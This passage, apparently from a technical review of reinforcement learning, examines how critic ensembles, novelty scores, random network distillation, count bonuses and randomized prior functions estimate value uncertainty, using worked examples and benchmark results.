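| Pulling the lever | 0, 5, 10 | 4.08 | 0, 5, 10 | 4.08 |
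| Second room | 0, 4.5, 9 | 3.67 | 0.83, 0.83, 0.83 | 0 |
| First room | 0, 4.05, 8.1 | 3.31 | 0.74, 0.74, 0.74 | 0 |

The lower confidence bounds are the same in both cases, 0.83 in the second room and 0.74 in the first. With a shared target, however, the critics no longer disagree in the visited rooms, because they have all fitted the same number. The remaining disagreement is a form of local uncertainty. A cautious agent that uses only the lower bound is unaffected, but an agent that explores or asks a person for help where its critics disagree gets no signal until it reaches the lever.

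### How a penalty becomes a bonus

In the corridor, training on one room did not affect the others. Ghasemipour and colleagues work out what happens when the critics are infinitely wide networks that generalise between inputs. Let X contain the state-action pairs in the dataset and R their rewards. Let X′ contain the pairs that follow, each consisting of a next state and the policy's action there. The matrix C = Θ(X′, X) · Θ(X, X)⁻¹ then holds the weights k for every pair in X′. After many rounds of training, the lower bounds on X′ are

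independent targets: S·C·R − √E[(S·e)²]

shared targets: S·C·R − S·√E[e²]

where S = 1 + γC + γ²C² + … and e = Q₀(X′) − C·Q₀(X). Squares and roots apply to each entry separately, and the sum must converge. The first term, S·C·R, is the average prediction without any pessimism. The vector e is the part of a critic's initial output that one round of training doesn't remove, and S carries it through later rounds.

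The two penalties differ only in the order of operations. With independent targets, each critic's deviation passes through the rounds before the spread is measured, and that spread can't be negative. With shared targets, the spread is measured first and then multiplied by S, which may have negative entries. A negative entry means that raising the target in one place lowers the prediction in another. For example, if a straight line passes through two points, raising the left point lowers the part of the line to the right of both points.

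Suppose the dataset has two transitions, and the entries of e are independent, with standard deviations of 1 for the first following pair and 4 for the second. The prediction for the first pair depends on the target of the second transition with a weight of −0.5, and all other weights are zero. With γ = 0.9, pessimism lowers the shared target for the second transition by 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. This raises the prediction for the first pair by 0.5 × 3.6 = 1.8, which is more than that pair's own penalty of 1, so the pair gets a net bonus of 0.8 for uncertainty. With independent targets, the standard deviation for the first pair is √(1² + 1.8²), or about 2.06, and the agent subtracts all of it.

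To check that such cases are easy to find, Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with linear critics and random states, actions and rewards. They discarded runs in which the values could diverge, and found a bonus for at least one state-action pair in 221 runs. Each run had 60 input dimensions and only 25 transitions, so the critics could easily extrapolate in odd ways. The simulations show that the bonus is easy to produce, but they are a poor guide to how often it occurs in real agents.

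They also tested whether critics disagree in the right places when part of the data is missing. States lie on a line from −1 to 1, the reward is at the right-hand end, and the policy always moves right by 0.1. They removed all data from the middle third. Values should be fairly certain to the right of this gap, but uncertain inside it and everywhere to its left, because the policy has to cross the gap from there. An ensemble of 64 small networks with independent targets showed this pattern. Disagreement was high on the left even though the data covered that region well, so it reflected value uncertainty and not just novelty.

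The infinite-width theory does not explain this success. When Ghasemipour and colleagues widened the networks from 32 to 32,768 units, using the weight scaling the theory assumes, disagreement became very small and approached what the formula predicts. With another scaling, which lets very wide networks keep learning features from the data, the expected pattern held at every width. The researchers suspect that feature learning explains the difference but have not proved it. The formula is good evidence that shared targets can go wrong, but weaker evidence of how much a practical ensemble will disagree on a novel input.

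### MSG

Ghasemipour and colleagues propose an offline method, Model Standard-deviation Gradients (MSG), that trains separate critics with independent targets. The actor then maximises the critics' mean prediction minus four or eight standard deviations. An optional term, taken from an earlier method called CQL, lowers the predicted values of the policy's actions and raises those of actions in the data.

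The hardest tests use a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The data contain recordings of it running along arbitrary paths, and the agent has to combine parts of these into a route to the far corner, where it receives the only reward. On the two datasets for the largest maze, MSG scored about 73 and 71 with 64 critics, where 100 would be perfect, and 47 and 58 with four critics. The best earlier method's reported scores were 40 and 48.

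Shared targets failed completely on the medium and large mazes with both 4 and 64 critics, although the code differed from MSG's by only two lines. On simpler walking and running tasks, four critics with a shared mean-minus-deviation target did worse than a single critic. With four critics, a shared minimum target matched MSG, but with 64 its performance dropped sharply on 7 of 12 datasets. The shared-target versions had only two random seeds per setting, while MSG had five in the mazes, but the maze differences are so large that they are hard to attribute to chance.

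The results are less clear about whether the disagreement is the right size. If it were an accurate standard deviation of a normally distributed error, subtracting four standard deviations would guard against an event with a probability of about 1 in 30,000. Such large multiples work best, which suggests that the raw disagreement is too small, although extra caution may also be needed because the actor searches for overrated actions. Ghasemipour and colleagues chose the multiple and the weight of the extra term by running the trained agents in the environment, which isn't possible when only offline data is available.

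Disagreement between critics was also rarely the only source of caution. On five of the six datasets with the four-legged robot, the best setting with 64 critics included the CQL-style term. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that term necessary when the data contained only expert behaviour, or when small deviations made the robot fall. They think the critics need some examples of poor actions before they can make sensible predictions about unseen ones. If so, an ensemble is least dependable where an offline agent has seen the fewest kinds of behaviour.

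### Taking the minimum of many critics

An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, had reached strong results with shared targets. Their method SAC-N extends soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that uses the smaller of two critics' predictions, to the minimum of N critics. If the predictions follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the expected minimum is approximately

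m − Φ⁻¹((N − π/8) / (N − π/4 + 1)) · σ

where Φ is the normal distribution function. The multiple of σ is about 1.6 for 10 critics, 2.3 for 50 and 3.0 for 500. Adding critics to SAC-N therefore makes the agent more cautious, even if it doesn't change the underlying disagreement.

An and colleagues checked that the penalty for disagreement between critics is larger for unfamiliar actions. Throughout training, the predictions of ten critics for a simulated running robot varied more for random actions than for actions in the data. This is encouraging but not a severe test, because an actor searches for actions with high lower bounds on their estimated value instead of choosing at random.

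The number of critics SAC-N needed varied greatly, from five or fewer on some datasets to 500 on one for a hopping robot. An and colleagues traced this to the gradients of the critics with respect to the action. Suppose all critics agree on an action a from the data. For a small step of length k in a direction w, their variance is approximately

Var[Q(s, a + kw)] ≈ k² · wᵀ · Var[∇Q(s, a)] · w

If the critics' gradients point in nearly the same direction, their predictions rise and fall together as the action moves away from the data. An and colleagues prove a bound on the critics' disagreement, assuming that the gradients have length 1 and the critics are linear near a. With ten critics, a three-dimensional action and a cosine similarity of 0.98 between the least similar pair of gradients, there is some direction in which the critics' predictions have a standard deviation of at most 0.08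 after a step of length 1. A single critic's prediction can change by up to 1 over such a step, so the actor may find a large apparent gain with almost no penalty.

Their second method, the Ensemble-Diversified Actor-Critic (EDAC), adds the cosine similarity between every pair of critics' gradients to the training loss, so the critics learn to slope in different directions around each action in the data. EDAC needed fewer than 50 critics on the hopping tasks, where SAC-N needed 200 to 500. In 2021, EDAC averaged 85.2 over 18 datasets of walking, running and hopping, compared with 84.5 for SAC-N and 73.7 for CQL. On a small dataset of 5,000 steps with a robotic hand, EDAC scored 52 and SAC-N scored 10. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but aligned gradients can cause the same failure in any ensemble.

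EDAC's diversity penalty acts on the critics' slopes with respect to actions at states from the dataset, so it has no direct effect at unseen states. It also creates disagreement between critics rather than measuring disagreement that arises from separate training. Two actions at the same distance from the data may receive similar uncertainty penalties even if the data constrain the value of one much more than the other, so disagreement in EDAC partly measures distance from the data.

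SAC-N's success seems to conflict with the failure of shared minimum targets in Ghasemipour and colleagues' experiments. This may be partly because the right number of critics differs so much between datasets that a fixed 64 critics is too cautious for some and not cautious enough for others. The tasks on which SAC-N did well also depended much less on joining separate paths than the mazes did.

### Uncertainty sets and learned caution

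SAC-N takes the minimum over its critics separately for each action. Suppose one critic predicts 10 for the first of two actions and 0 for the second, and another critic predicts the reverse. The minimum is 0 for both actions, so a policy that chooses each action half the time also gets a pessimistic value of 0, although both critics value that policy at 5. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) replaces the list of critics with a set of plausible value vectors, each with one entry per action, and trains on the worst vector in the set. The paper shows that SAC-N corresponds to a box containing every combination of the critics' predictions. A smaller set, containing only weighted averages of the critics' vectors, gives 5 in the example, which matches both critics. The paper mainly uses an ellipsoid, which accounts for how the predictions for different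 actions vary together.

A better-shaped set removes needless caution, but it contains no information beyond the predictions used to build it. If all critics agree on a wrong value for a novel state, the box, the averages and the ellipsoid all shrink to that value. Chenreddy and Delage warn that their training objective may cause this collapse. It pulls every plausible value towards one shared target, so the best fit is a single value unless early stopping, a prior or other regularisation prevents it.

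Some online methods also still use shared targets. In *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics*, Werge, Wu and colleagues (2025) train every critic on the ensemble's mean plus a learned multiple κ of its disagreement, and use a second learned multiple for the actor. The agent raises κ when most targets in a batch are below the current predictions and lowers it when most are above. This makes values more accurate on average over the agent's recent experience, but it does not aim to keep disagreement high on novel inputs.

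Their convergence proof assumes infinitely wide networks and requires |κ| to be below (1 − γ)/(γL), where L limits how fast disagreement can change with the predictions. For ten critics L is 10/9, so with γ = 0.99 the limit is about 0.009. That permits almost no caution or optimism in the targets, and the proof doesn't cover the larger values an agent may need.

### Cheaper ensembles

With 64 separate critics, MSG trained at 11% of the speed of a single critic. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried three designs from image classification and similar fields that need less computation. A multi-head network, like bootstrapped DQN, has one shared body and 64 outputs, and ran at 88% of the single critic's speed. A multi-input multi-output network receives several copies of the input and returns one prediction for each. A batch ensemble shares weight matrices among its members, and each member rescales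 them with its own small vectors.

Batch ensembles did best of the three on the simpler movement tasks, but in the mazes all three failed with most settings. Ghasemipour and colleagues don't establish why, but feature collapse could plausibly explain the multi-head network's failures. If its shared layers give a new observation the same features as a familiar one, each head repeats its prediction for the familiar one, and the heads agree. Separate networks can make different mistakes in their early layers. Osband and colleagues had already noted that sharing layers reduces diversity among the heads, although their multi-head agent still explored well.

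Another way to save training time is to build an ensemble from one finished network. *Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) adds random changes to the weights of a hidden layer, then refits the next layer so that its outputs on a set of familiar inputs stay close to the original ones. Repeating this gives many networks that nearly agree on the familiar inputs and may disagree elsewhere. They can still nearly agree on a novel input if the random changes affect it in the same way as familiar inputs, because the refitting then cancels the effect of the changes there too.

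Quint tested the method on models that predict a simulated robot's next state, and on image and text classifiers, but not on critics. It would probably miss a critic's value uncertainty. In the corridor, the refitting would keep all members close to the original prediction in the first two rooms, however much they differed about the lever. The members never go through TD learning, so their disagreement about the lever would not spread back to those rooms.

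### Critics with a common history

Critics with separate initial weights usually share an architecture, data and training procedure, so they may make the same mistakes and are not independent samples of what the agent might believe. Suppose each critic's error on a novel input has a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two critics have a correlation of ρ. The expected variance among the critics is then (1 − ρ)σ². With σ = 4 and ρ = 0.75, the standard deviation among the critics is about 2, half the size of their typical error. Adding more critics gives a more precise estimate of this spread but does not bring it closer to 4.

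Training each critic on a random part of the data helps less than it seems to, because consecutive steps in an episode resemble each other. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Minimax Optimality and Spectral Routing for Majority-Vote Ensembles under Markov Dependence*, prove that the covariance between classifiers trained on random resamples of such a sequence has a minimum that grows with the square of the number of steps the sequence takes to become nearly independent of its past. The theorem covers classifiers that vote, so it applies to critics only by analogy, but the cause is the same. Two resamples may contain different steps from the same few episodes, and neither contains steps from episodes the agent never had.

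Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, also warn that agreement between critics may reflect a bias that they all have. Their five critics, which predict safety costs, have different initial weights and random subsets of the data, but share the same episodes and TD targets. Hou and colleagues therefore treat independence as an idealisation in their analysis. When they removed a region from the data, disagreement there rose, but its size did not generally track the prediction error.

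Valdettaro, Li and Faisal (2026), in *Conservative Value Priors*, consider the theoretical basis of ensemble uncertainty under TD learning unsettled, and do not rely on disagreement to make their critic cautious. Instead, the critic starts with a prior that the policy performs poorly, and its predictions rise only where the data justify it. In their analysis of deterministic environments, a state-action pair counts as supported only if the data determine its value under the policy. By that definition, walking from the first room of the corridor towards the untried lever is unsupported, even after a thousand visits. However, the proof assumes a table with a separate entry for each pair, and a neural network that applies the same idea must still generalise to inputs outside its data.

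## Can a separate novelty measure catch what the learned estimate misses?

A network that estimates uncertainty may give a low estimate for an input unlike anything in its training data. An agent can guard against this by separately computing a novelty score, which measures how unfamiliar the input is, and keeping the uncertainty estimate at or above a minimum set by that score. This works only if the score is high on unseen inputs, and in large environments the score usually comes from a neural network too.

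### A floor under the learned estimate

*Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) adds such a floor to an agent that plans ahead. Monte Carlo tree search is the planning method used by the game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero. Before each move, the program simulates many possible futures and uses a critic to value the state where each simulation stops. AlphaZero simulates with the true rules of the environment, while MuZero learns a model of them. The 2022 method attaches a variance to each value. The search passes these variances back through the simulated steps, multiplying by γ² at each one, and favours actions with a high value plus β standard deviations.

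The variance at the end of a simulation comes from a network, û, trained on the uncertainty Bellman equation. Oren and colleagues warn that such a learned function may not detect that a state is new, although exploration depends on high estimates there. They therefore use

U(s) = max( û(s), η(s, π(s)) / (1 − γ²) )

where η is the novelty score of the policy's action in s. The division accounts for later steps. If every later step were as novel as this one, the total would be η · (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …), which equals η / (1 − γ²). With γ = 0.99, the floor is about 50 times the novelty score. Suppose the score is 1 for an untried action and 0.001 after a thousand tries.

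| State | Network's output û | Novelty η | Floor | Estimate used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 4 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 4 |
| Novel | 0.5 | 1 | 50.3 | 50.3 |

The floor has no effect in the familiar state, so the network's estimate can still include uncertainty about what comes later. In the novel state, the floor sets the estimate regardless of the network's output.

Some of their agents also use the floor in the training targets for û, which stops an underestimate from spreading back to earlier states. In the corridor, where γ = 0.9, the factor is 5.26. If the novelty score for the untried lever is 25, its correct variance, the floor is 131.6. The second room's target is then 0.81 × 131.6 = 106.6. It was 0.81 when the lever's variance was underestimated as 1, and the correct figure is 20.25. The floor is too high because it allows for endless novelty after the lever, but pulling the lever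 ends the episode. An exploring agent would still correctly walk to the lever, but a cautious agent that subtracts one standard deviation would value the second room at 4.5 − 10.3 = −5.8, although no reward in the corridor is negative.

The theory behind the search requires something like this floor. Oren and colleagues prove that the highest sum of value and a multiple of its standard deviation is, with a chosen probability, an upper bound on the best achievable value. For a probability of 95%, the multiple is about 4.5. The proof assumes that the agent knows the true transitions and assigns every untried action the largest variance its reward could have. A table can do this exactly, but in a large environment this rule would make the agent try every action in every state. Oren and colleagues therefore accept that a practical score has to treat new states that resemble old ones as less novel.

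### Results on Deep Sea

Oren and colleagues compared their search with an agent that plans normally and adds uncertainty only when it chooses its actual move. On a 40-by-40 Deep Sea grid, they recorded how many steps each agent took to first reach the goal. The averages below cover only the runs that reached it, and the percentages show the share of runs that did.

| Planning model and novelty score | Uncertainty in the search | Uncertainty only at the final choice |
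|---|---|---|
| True model, random network distillation | 10,539 (94%) | 22,801 (91%) |
| Learned abstract model, visit counts | 14,339 (100%) | 29,945 (57%) |
| Learned model of observations, random network distillation | 15,241 (95%) | 22,497 (85%) |

Agents with no uncertainty estimate never reached the goal in 20 runs per setting. Searching with uncertainty clearly helps, but no experiment tested it without the floor, so the results don't show how much the floor contributes.

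Heat maps from one training run come closest to showing the problem the floor addresses. The search gave high uncertainty to states that lead towards unvisited parts of the grid more consistently than the network's own predictions did. Oren and colleagues attribute this difference to the search, which averages many predictions. The floor may also have contributed, since it applies at the end of every simulation.

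The novelty scores in these tests were unusually good. With the abstract model, the agent used the real environment's rules to look up the true states and counted visits to them. With random network distillation, Oren and colleagues designed the networks to give low scores to observed actions and high scores to unobserved ones, and tuned the scale for Deep Sea. In most environments, researchers can't make such a check because they have no list of the unvisited states.

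In another of their experiments, the choice of novelty score affected how soon the agent found a solution. The agent writes programs in a language with a single instruction and receives a reward only for a correct program. The shortest known solution to the harder task requires six choices among 16 options, which gives about 16 million combinations. One agent counted visits to the complete state, including the program so far, so every new program looked equally new. Another counted only the example input and output before and after the program ran. Both beat ordinary AlphaZero, but the agent with the narrower count found a correct program much earlier because it did not keep exploring programs that had the same effect.

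### Optimism from counts

The method of Rashid and colleagues also takes its optimism from outside the network, adding C / (N + 1)^M to the predicted value of an action tried N times. They illustrate the need for it with a single state and two actions, one worth 0.1 and the other worth 1. If all predictions start at zero, an agent that always takes the action with the highest prediction chooses its first action at random. That action's prediction then rises, so the agent repeats it forever. Adding a novelty bonus to the reward makes this worse, since only the action already tried receives the bonus.

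With C = 1 and M = 2, both actions start with a total of 1. If the agent tries the worse action first and the critic learns its value of 0.1, that action's total falls to 0.1 + 1/4 = 0.35. The untried action's total is still 1, so the agent tries it next and finds the better reward.

The formula imitates a table in which every entry starts at the highest possible value and is completely overwritten at the first visit. This is the same as starting at zero and adding a bonus that disappears after one visit, and a large M comes close to it. Gradient descent cannot overwrite a network's prediction in one update, so Rashid and colleagues recommend a smaller M, which makes the bonus fade more slowly. If rewards are at most 1 per step, setting C = 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99, guarantees that the estimated value of an untried action is at least as high as its best possible return.

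When values are stored in a table, they prove that with M of at least 1 the agent's total shortfall against the best policy grows only with the square root of the number of steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also show that leaving the bonus out when choosing actions can make the shortfall grow in proportion to the number of steps, even in simple environments. Their experiments are more informative about the added term than those of Oren and colleagues are about the floor. One baseline received a bonus from approximate counts as reward but had no optimism for untried actions, and it explored less well on tasks with sparse rewards.

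Oren's floor protects an estimate of variance, while this bonus protects the value. Neither depends on how the critic or the uncertainty network generalises, but both need a score that identifies untried actions.

### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) replaces the count with a prediction error, so it can also be used where observations rarely repeat. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced it as a bonus for exploration. It works as follows:

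1. Create a network f̄ with random weights and never train it. It turns each input x into a list of numbers that mean nothing in particular.
2. Train another network, f, to predict those numbers on the inputs the agent meets.
3. Use the squared error ‖f(x) − f̄(x)‖² as the novelty score of x.

Training has made the error small on familiar inputs. f has not been trained to match f̄ on new inputs, so the error should be large there. Because f̄ always gives the same output for the same input, randomness in the rewards or transitions doesn't make its output on a familiar input hard to predict. With this bonus, Burda and colleagues' agent was the first to beat average human performance on Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very sparse rewards, without using human demonstrations or the game's internal state.

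RND still depends on how f generalises. Suppose that, for an action a, the fixed network computes 2a + 1 + 0.4(a³ − a), and the trainable one is the flexible estimator from earlier, wa + b + c(a³ − a), with c starting at −0.1. Training on the actions −1, 0 and 1 brings w to 2 and b to 1 but leaves c unchanged, because a³ − a is zero at all three. At a = 3 the outputs differ by 0.5 × 24 = 12, so the novelty score is 144. At a = 0.5, also untried, the score is only 0.035. If c had started at 0.4, the score would be zero everywhere.

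RND should still miss fewer new inputs than an uncertainty network. An uncertainty network misses a new input if it outputs the same small number that it does for most familiar inputs. RND gives a new input a low score only if f matches the arbitrary value of f̄ for every number in the list. This protection depends on the variety in f̄. If f̄ were a straight line, a linear f could learn it from two points and the score would be zero everywhere else.

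### Does RND detect unseen actions?

For offline agents, RND has a disputed record. Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, reversed the exploration bonus and subtracted novelty from the critic's predictions. The TD target becomes

r + γ · (Q(s′, a′) − b(s′, a′))

where b is the novelty score times a weight. The penalty sits inside the target, so TD learning carries it back to earlier steps. RND performed poorly in this role. Rezaeifar and colleagues found that it was "not discriminative enough" to separate the dataset's state-action pairs from others. They suspected that RND suits images, from which random networks are known to extract useful features, better than lists of joint angles combined with continuous actions. They used the reconstruction error of an autoencoder instead, a network that compresses its input and tries to restore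 it.

In *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) repeated the test and got the opposite result. They paired states from a dataset of a simulated two-legged walker with the recorded actions, the same actions plus random noise of various strengths, and completely random actions. RND gave clearly higher scores to the altered actions, and it separated them from the recorded ones about as well as the disagreement among 25 trained critics did.

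The only difference Nikulin and colleagues could find in the published code was that Rezaeifar and colleagues' trainable network had two fewer layers than the fixed one. A trainable network that is too small can't match the fixed one even on familiar inputs, so the error is high everywhere and barely separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the settings behind the published results are unknown. Nikulin and colleagues also found that a trainable network larger than the fixed one sometimes predicted its output well on unseen inputs, which gave those inputs low novelty scores when they should have been high. They therefore kept the two networks similar in size.

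The test covers only unseen actions in familiar states. It also alters the actions at random, as the check on SAC-N's critics does, so it can miss unseen actions with low novelty scores that an actor would find.

Even with an RND that could detect unseen actions, the offline agent scored below both CQL and the ensemble method SAC-N. Nikulin and colleagues suspected that the actor could not learn from the novelty penalty to choose familiar actions. To check, they removed the critic and trained the actor only to minimise novelty, with a small added reward for randomness. The actor should then have copied the dataset's actions, but with most designs of RND's fixed network it did not, and its actions sometimes moved further from the data during training.

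The cause was the way the fixed network combined the state with the action. The usual method, concatenation, joins them into a single list. Feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM) instead processes the action into features h and lets the state scale and shift them:

g(s) · h + k(s)

where g and k are computed from the state and the multiplication applies to each feature separately. With FiLM, the actor learned to copy the dataset. In a small example with two-dimensional actions, Nikulin and colleagues plotted the direction in which the novelty score falls fastest. With concatenation, the arrows pointed towards the familiar actions only from close by and were otherwise erratic. With FiLM, they pointed there from everywhere. A cautious actor needs such a slope, while an agent that only asks for human help when novelty is high does not.

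The resulting agent, SAC-RND, averaged 85.2 on 18 walking, running and hopping datasets, the same as the ensemble method EDAC. On the four-legged robot mazes it averaged 76.6, compared with 83.6 for MSG. SAC-RND completed a million training steps in about 20 minutes, while SAC-N with 500 critics took seven hours.

These scores came from four runs per dataset, and some varied greatly. On one medium-sized maze, the average was 65.5 with a standard deviation of 35.7. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) lists later results for SAC-RND over ten runs, which average 82.6 on the movement tasks but only 60.9 on the mazes. In a preliminary comparison on six datasets, the average ranged from 67 to 100 depending on how the trainable network combined state and action.

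RND scores also have no natural units, so they don't show how wrong a value prediction may be. Nikulin and colleagues chose the penalty weight separately for each dataset by running trained agents in the environment. The best weights on the movement tasks ranged from 0.1 to 25.

### Counting visits with coin flips

The coin-flip network of Lobel and colleagues, which learns to predict the average of a state's random signs, produces a score with a definite meaning. The average of n random signs has an expected square of 1/n. Suppose an agent visits a state three times and draws four signs at each visit:

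| | Coin 1 | Coin 2 | Coin 3 | Coin 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit 1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Visit 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Visit 3 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Average | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1 | 1/3 |

The squares of the averages are 1/9, 1/9, 1 and 1/9, and their mean is 1/3, which is one over the number of visits, n. Other draws would give somewhat different answers, so Lobel and colleagues use 20 coins to reduce the noise. The score is the square root of this mean, or about 1/√n.

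In a test on images of a 42-by-42 grid, this score matched the true visit counts much more closely than RND did. RND's scores varied widely among states with the same count and fell faster than 1/√n in states with many visits. However, the comparison covers only states the agent had visited.

The derivation does not cover unseen states, since 1/√n is undefined for n = 0. For the linear network that Lobel and colleagues analyse, the expected square of the score is the last-layer formula described earlier, with β = 1. That formula gives a score for a new state that combines familiar features. But if a new state has only features that no visited state has had, the weights for those features are untrained. The smallest weights that fit the data are zero there, so the score is zero, although the uncertainty would be unlimited under ordinary statistics. This matches the collapse towards zero described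 earlier.

Their remedy is to add the output of a fixed random network, scaled so that its mean square on visited states is 1. If the trainable part outputs zero on a new state, the total score is about 1, as if the agent had visited the state once. This assumes that the fixed network's output on the new state is of typical size and that the trainable part doesn't cancel it.

Lobel and colleagues also tested the effect of the fixed network alone by replacing every coin flip with a zero. The trainable network then learned only to cancel the fixed network's output, which makes the method equivalent to RND. States visited more than once got almost no bonus. States visited exactly once split into a group with high bonuses and a group with low ones, and the researchers think the trainable network had already trained on the low group. The fixed network thus seems to raise the bonus for states not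 yet used in training, while the coin flips make the bonus decline gradually with further visits.

If the agent deletes old experience, states it used to visit often can drop out of the training data and later look new again. To limit this on Montezuma's Revenge, Lobel and colleagues stored 20 million states and reserved 160 GB of memory.

### Several random targets

Distributional RND, from Yang and colleagues, combines the prediction error with the count. They point out that RND's scores are already uneven before any training, when every input is equally new, and that after long training they don't reflect how often the agent has seen each input. Instead of one fixed network they use N. At each visit to x, the method picks one of them at random as the target, so the trainable network f learns the average of the targets it has received. Let μ(x) be the mean of the N outputs and B(x) the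 mean of their squares. After n visits to x, the quantity

(f(x)² − μ(x)²) / (B(x) − μ(x)²)

has an expected value of 1/n. Its square root is a count bonus, which the method adds to a distance bonus, ‖f(x) − μ(x)‖², with fixed weights.

The estimate of 1/n can be very noisy. Suppose two fixed networks output 1 and 3 for some input, so that μ = 2 and B = 5. After one visit, f has learned either 1 or 3, and the estimate is either −3 or 5. These average to the correct value of 1, but neither is a sensible estimate. Coin-flip labels of −1 and +1 avoid this problem because they give exactly 1 after one visit. Lobel and colleagues prove that, among random labels with mean 0 and variance 1, coin flips give the least noisy estimate of 1/n. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is noisy at low counts and rely on the distance bonus there.

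For an unseen input, distributional RND depends mainly on the distance bonus, which is RND with an averaged target. Averaging makes this bonus depend more on the trainable network. In Yang and colleagues' linear analysis, the expected distance bonus before training is (1 + 1/N) · σ²‖x‖², where σ² is the variance of the random weights and N is the number of fixed target networks. The 1 comes from the trainable network's initial weights, and the 1/N comes from the fixed networks, which partly cancel when averaged. With N = 10, about 91% of the bonus depends on the trainable network, so little of it is left if training pulls that network's output on unseen inputs towards zero. Yang and colleagues wanted to make the bonuses more even across inputs, and using more targets does shrink the gaps between them. But in this analysis it shrinks every bonus by the same factor, so an input with four times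 the expected bonus of another still has four times as much.

Over 100 randomly chosen datasets, distributional RND's scores were much closer to uniform than RND's before training, and closer to 1/√n afterwards. Uniformity before training is a poor test of reliability on unseen inputs, because a network can generalise misleadingly only after it has trained on something. The offline results are more encouraging, with distributional RND averaging 86.0 on the movement tasks and 76.0 on the mazes, above the later SAC-RND scores of 82.6 and 60.9.

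*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the target from a normal distribution for each state and analyses how the bonus shrinks. The analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, as if each state were a separate entry in a table. In practice, neural networks produce the distributions and generalise across states, so similar states may have similar distributions.

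### Novelty that doesn't matter for value

Even a perfect novelty score can be a poor guide to how wrong the critic is. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) argue this in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a linear bandit. In this one-step problem, each action is a list x of d numbers, and the average reward is their weighted sum, x · θ. The agent doesn't know the weights θ.

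Suppose expected reward is linear in a two-dimensional action, and the agent has tried the actions (1, 0) and (0, 1) a thousand times each, with average rewards of 3 and 4. It has never tried (0.6, 0.8) or anything close to it, so a count of similar actions would be zero. Because reward is linear, the expected reward for (0.6, 0.8) must be about 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. If single rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of this prediction is only 0.03. A minimum uncertainty based on novelty would replace this correct uncertainty estimate with a large one.

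The number of wasted trials grows quickly with the number of dimensions, d. An agent that explores by counts needs on the order of 1/ε^d trials to come within a distance ε of every possible action, while one that tracks its uncertainty about θ needs on the order of d. With ten dimensions and ε = 0.1, the first agent needs ten billion trials and the second needs ten, ignoring constant factors.

A novelty score can also be too low. Osband and colleagues note that a situation that differs only slightly from a common one may still call for exploration, as when a small key appears in a familiar room. A novelty score learned from images reflects visual changes, but it isn't trained to distinguish the ones that affect the reward.

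They also tested a count bonus on a chain of states with the reward at the far end. They gave the agent the true visit counts, which ruled out errors in the novelty score, and tried a range of bonus sizes. The agent still learned much more slowly than an ensemble of critics with fixed random functions added. They suggest that such bonuses carry uncertainty inefficiently over many steps, so the result doesn't clearly show that novelty itself was the wrong signal.

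The bandit example also depends on the agent knowing that rewards are linear. If they are not, the prediction of 5 for (0.6, 0.8) may be badly wrong, and the standard deviation of 0.03 would be the kind of overconfident estimate the floor is meant to correct. A deep critic's designer rarely knows how well it generalises. Taking the larger of the two numbers always assumes the greater uncertainty, which hurts an offline agent more than an explorer because only the explorer then tests the action.

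## Can a random function built into the critic preserve uncertainty?

Novelty scores and count bonuses add uncertainty from outside the critic. Another approach puts a random function inside each critic, so that predictions on unfamiliar inputs differ for a reason that training can't easily remove. In 2018, Osband and colleagues proposed critics of the form

Qₖ(s, a) = fₖ(s, a) + β · pₖ(s, a)

where fₖ is a trainable network, pₖ is a random network that never changes (the prior function), and β sets its size. Each critic k has its own prior function. Training makes the sum fit the targets, so fₖ learns to cancel pₖ on inputs in the data. On other inputs nothing forces it to, and the different priors keep the predictions apart.

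For example, suppose three critics have the prior c·a³, with c equal to −0.1, 0 and 0.1, and fₖ is a straight line initialised at zero. Training towards a target of 1 at the actions −1, 0 and 1 changes the line to 1 − c·a, which offsets the prior at those actions. Each critic becomes 1 + c(a³ − a), the flexible estimator from earlier, and at a = 3 they predict −1.4, 1 and 3.4.

How much of this spread remains depends on how fₖ generalises. Suppose fₖ has its own cubic term, whose coefficient also starts at zero. Since a and a³ are equal at all three actions, gradient descent changes both coefficients by the same amount, and each term cancels half of the prior at those actions. The predictions at a = 3 are then −0.2, 1 and 2.2, so the spread has halved even though there is no data at that action.

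Osband and colleagues use a regression on eleven points to show why a prior is needed. Every target is zero except the rightmost. An ordinary ensemble showed almost no uncertainty anywhere. Resampling the data made the ensemble uncertain to the right of the points but not to the left, where the targets are zero in every resample. Likewise, if an agent has never received a reward, its critics may all learn to predict zero for every state.

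The full algorithm is bootstrapped DQN with a fixed prior in each critic. The prior is included in both the critic's prediction and its own target, r + γ · max Qₖ(s′, a′). Each observed step enters each critic's data with probability one half.

### The linear case

For linear models, a version of this method matches Bayesian inference exactly. Suppose the target is a weighted sum of the inputs plus normal noise of variance σ², and the unknown weights have a normal prior with variance λ. The method draws weights θ̃ from the prior and adds fresh noise of variance σ² to every target. It then keeps θ̃ fixed and fits extra weights θ by minimising the total squared error of predictions made with θ̃ + θ, plus (σ²/λ)·‖θ‖². Osband and colleagues prove that θ̃ + θ is then a random draw from the Bayesian posterior.

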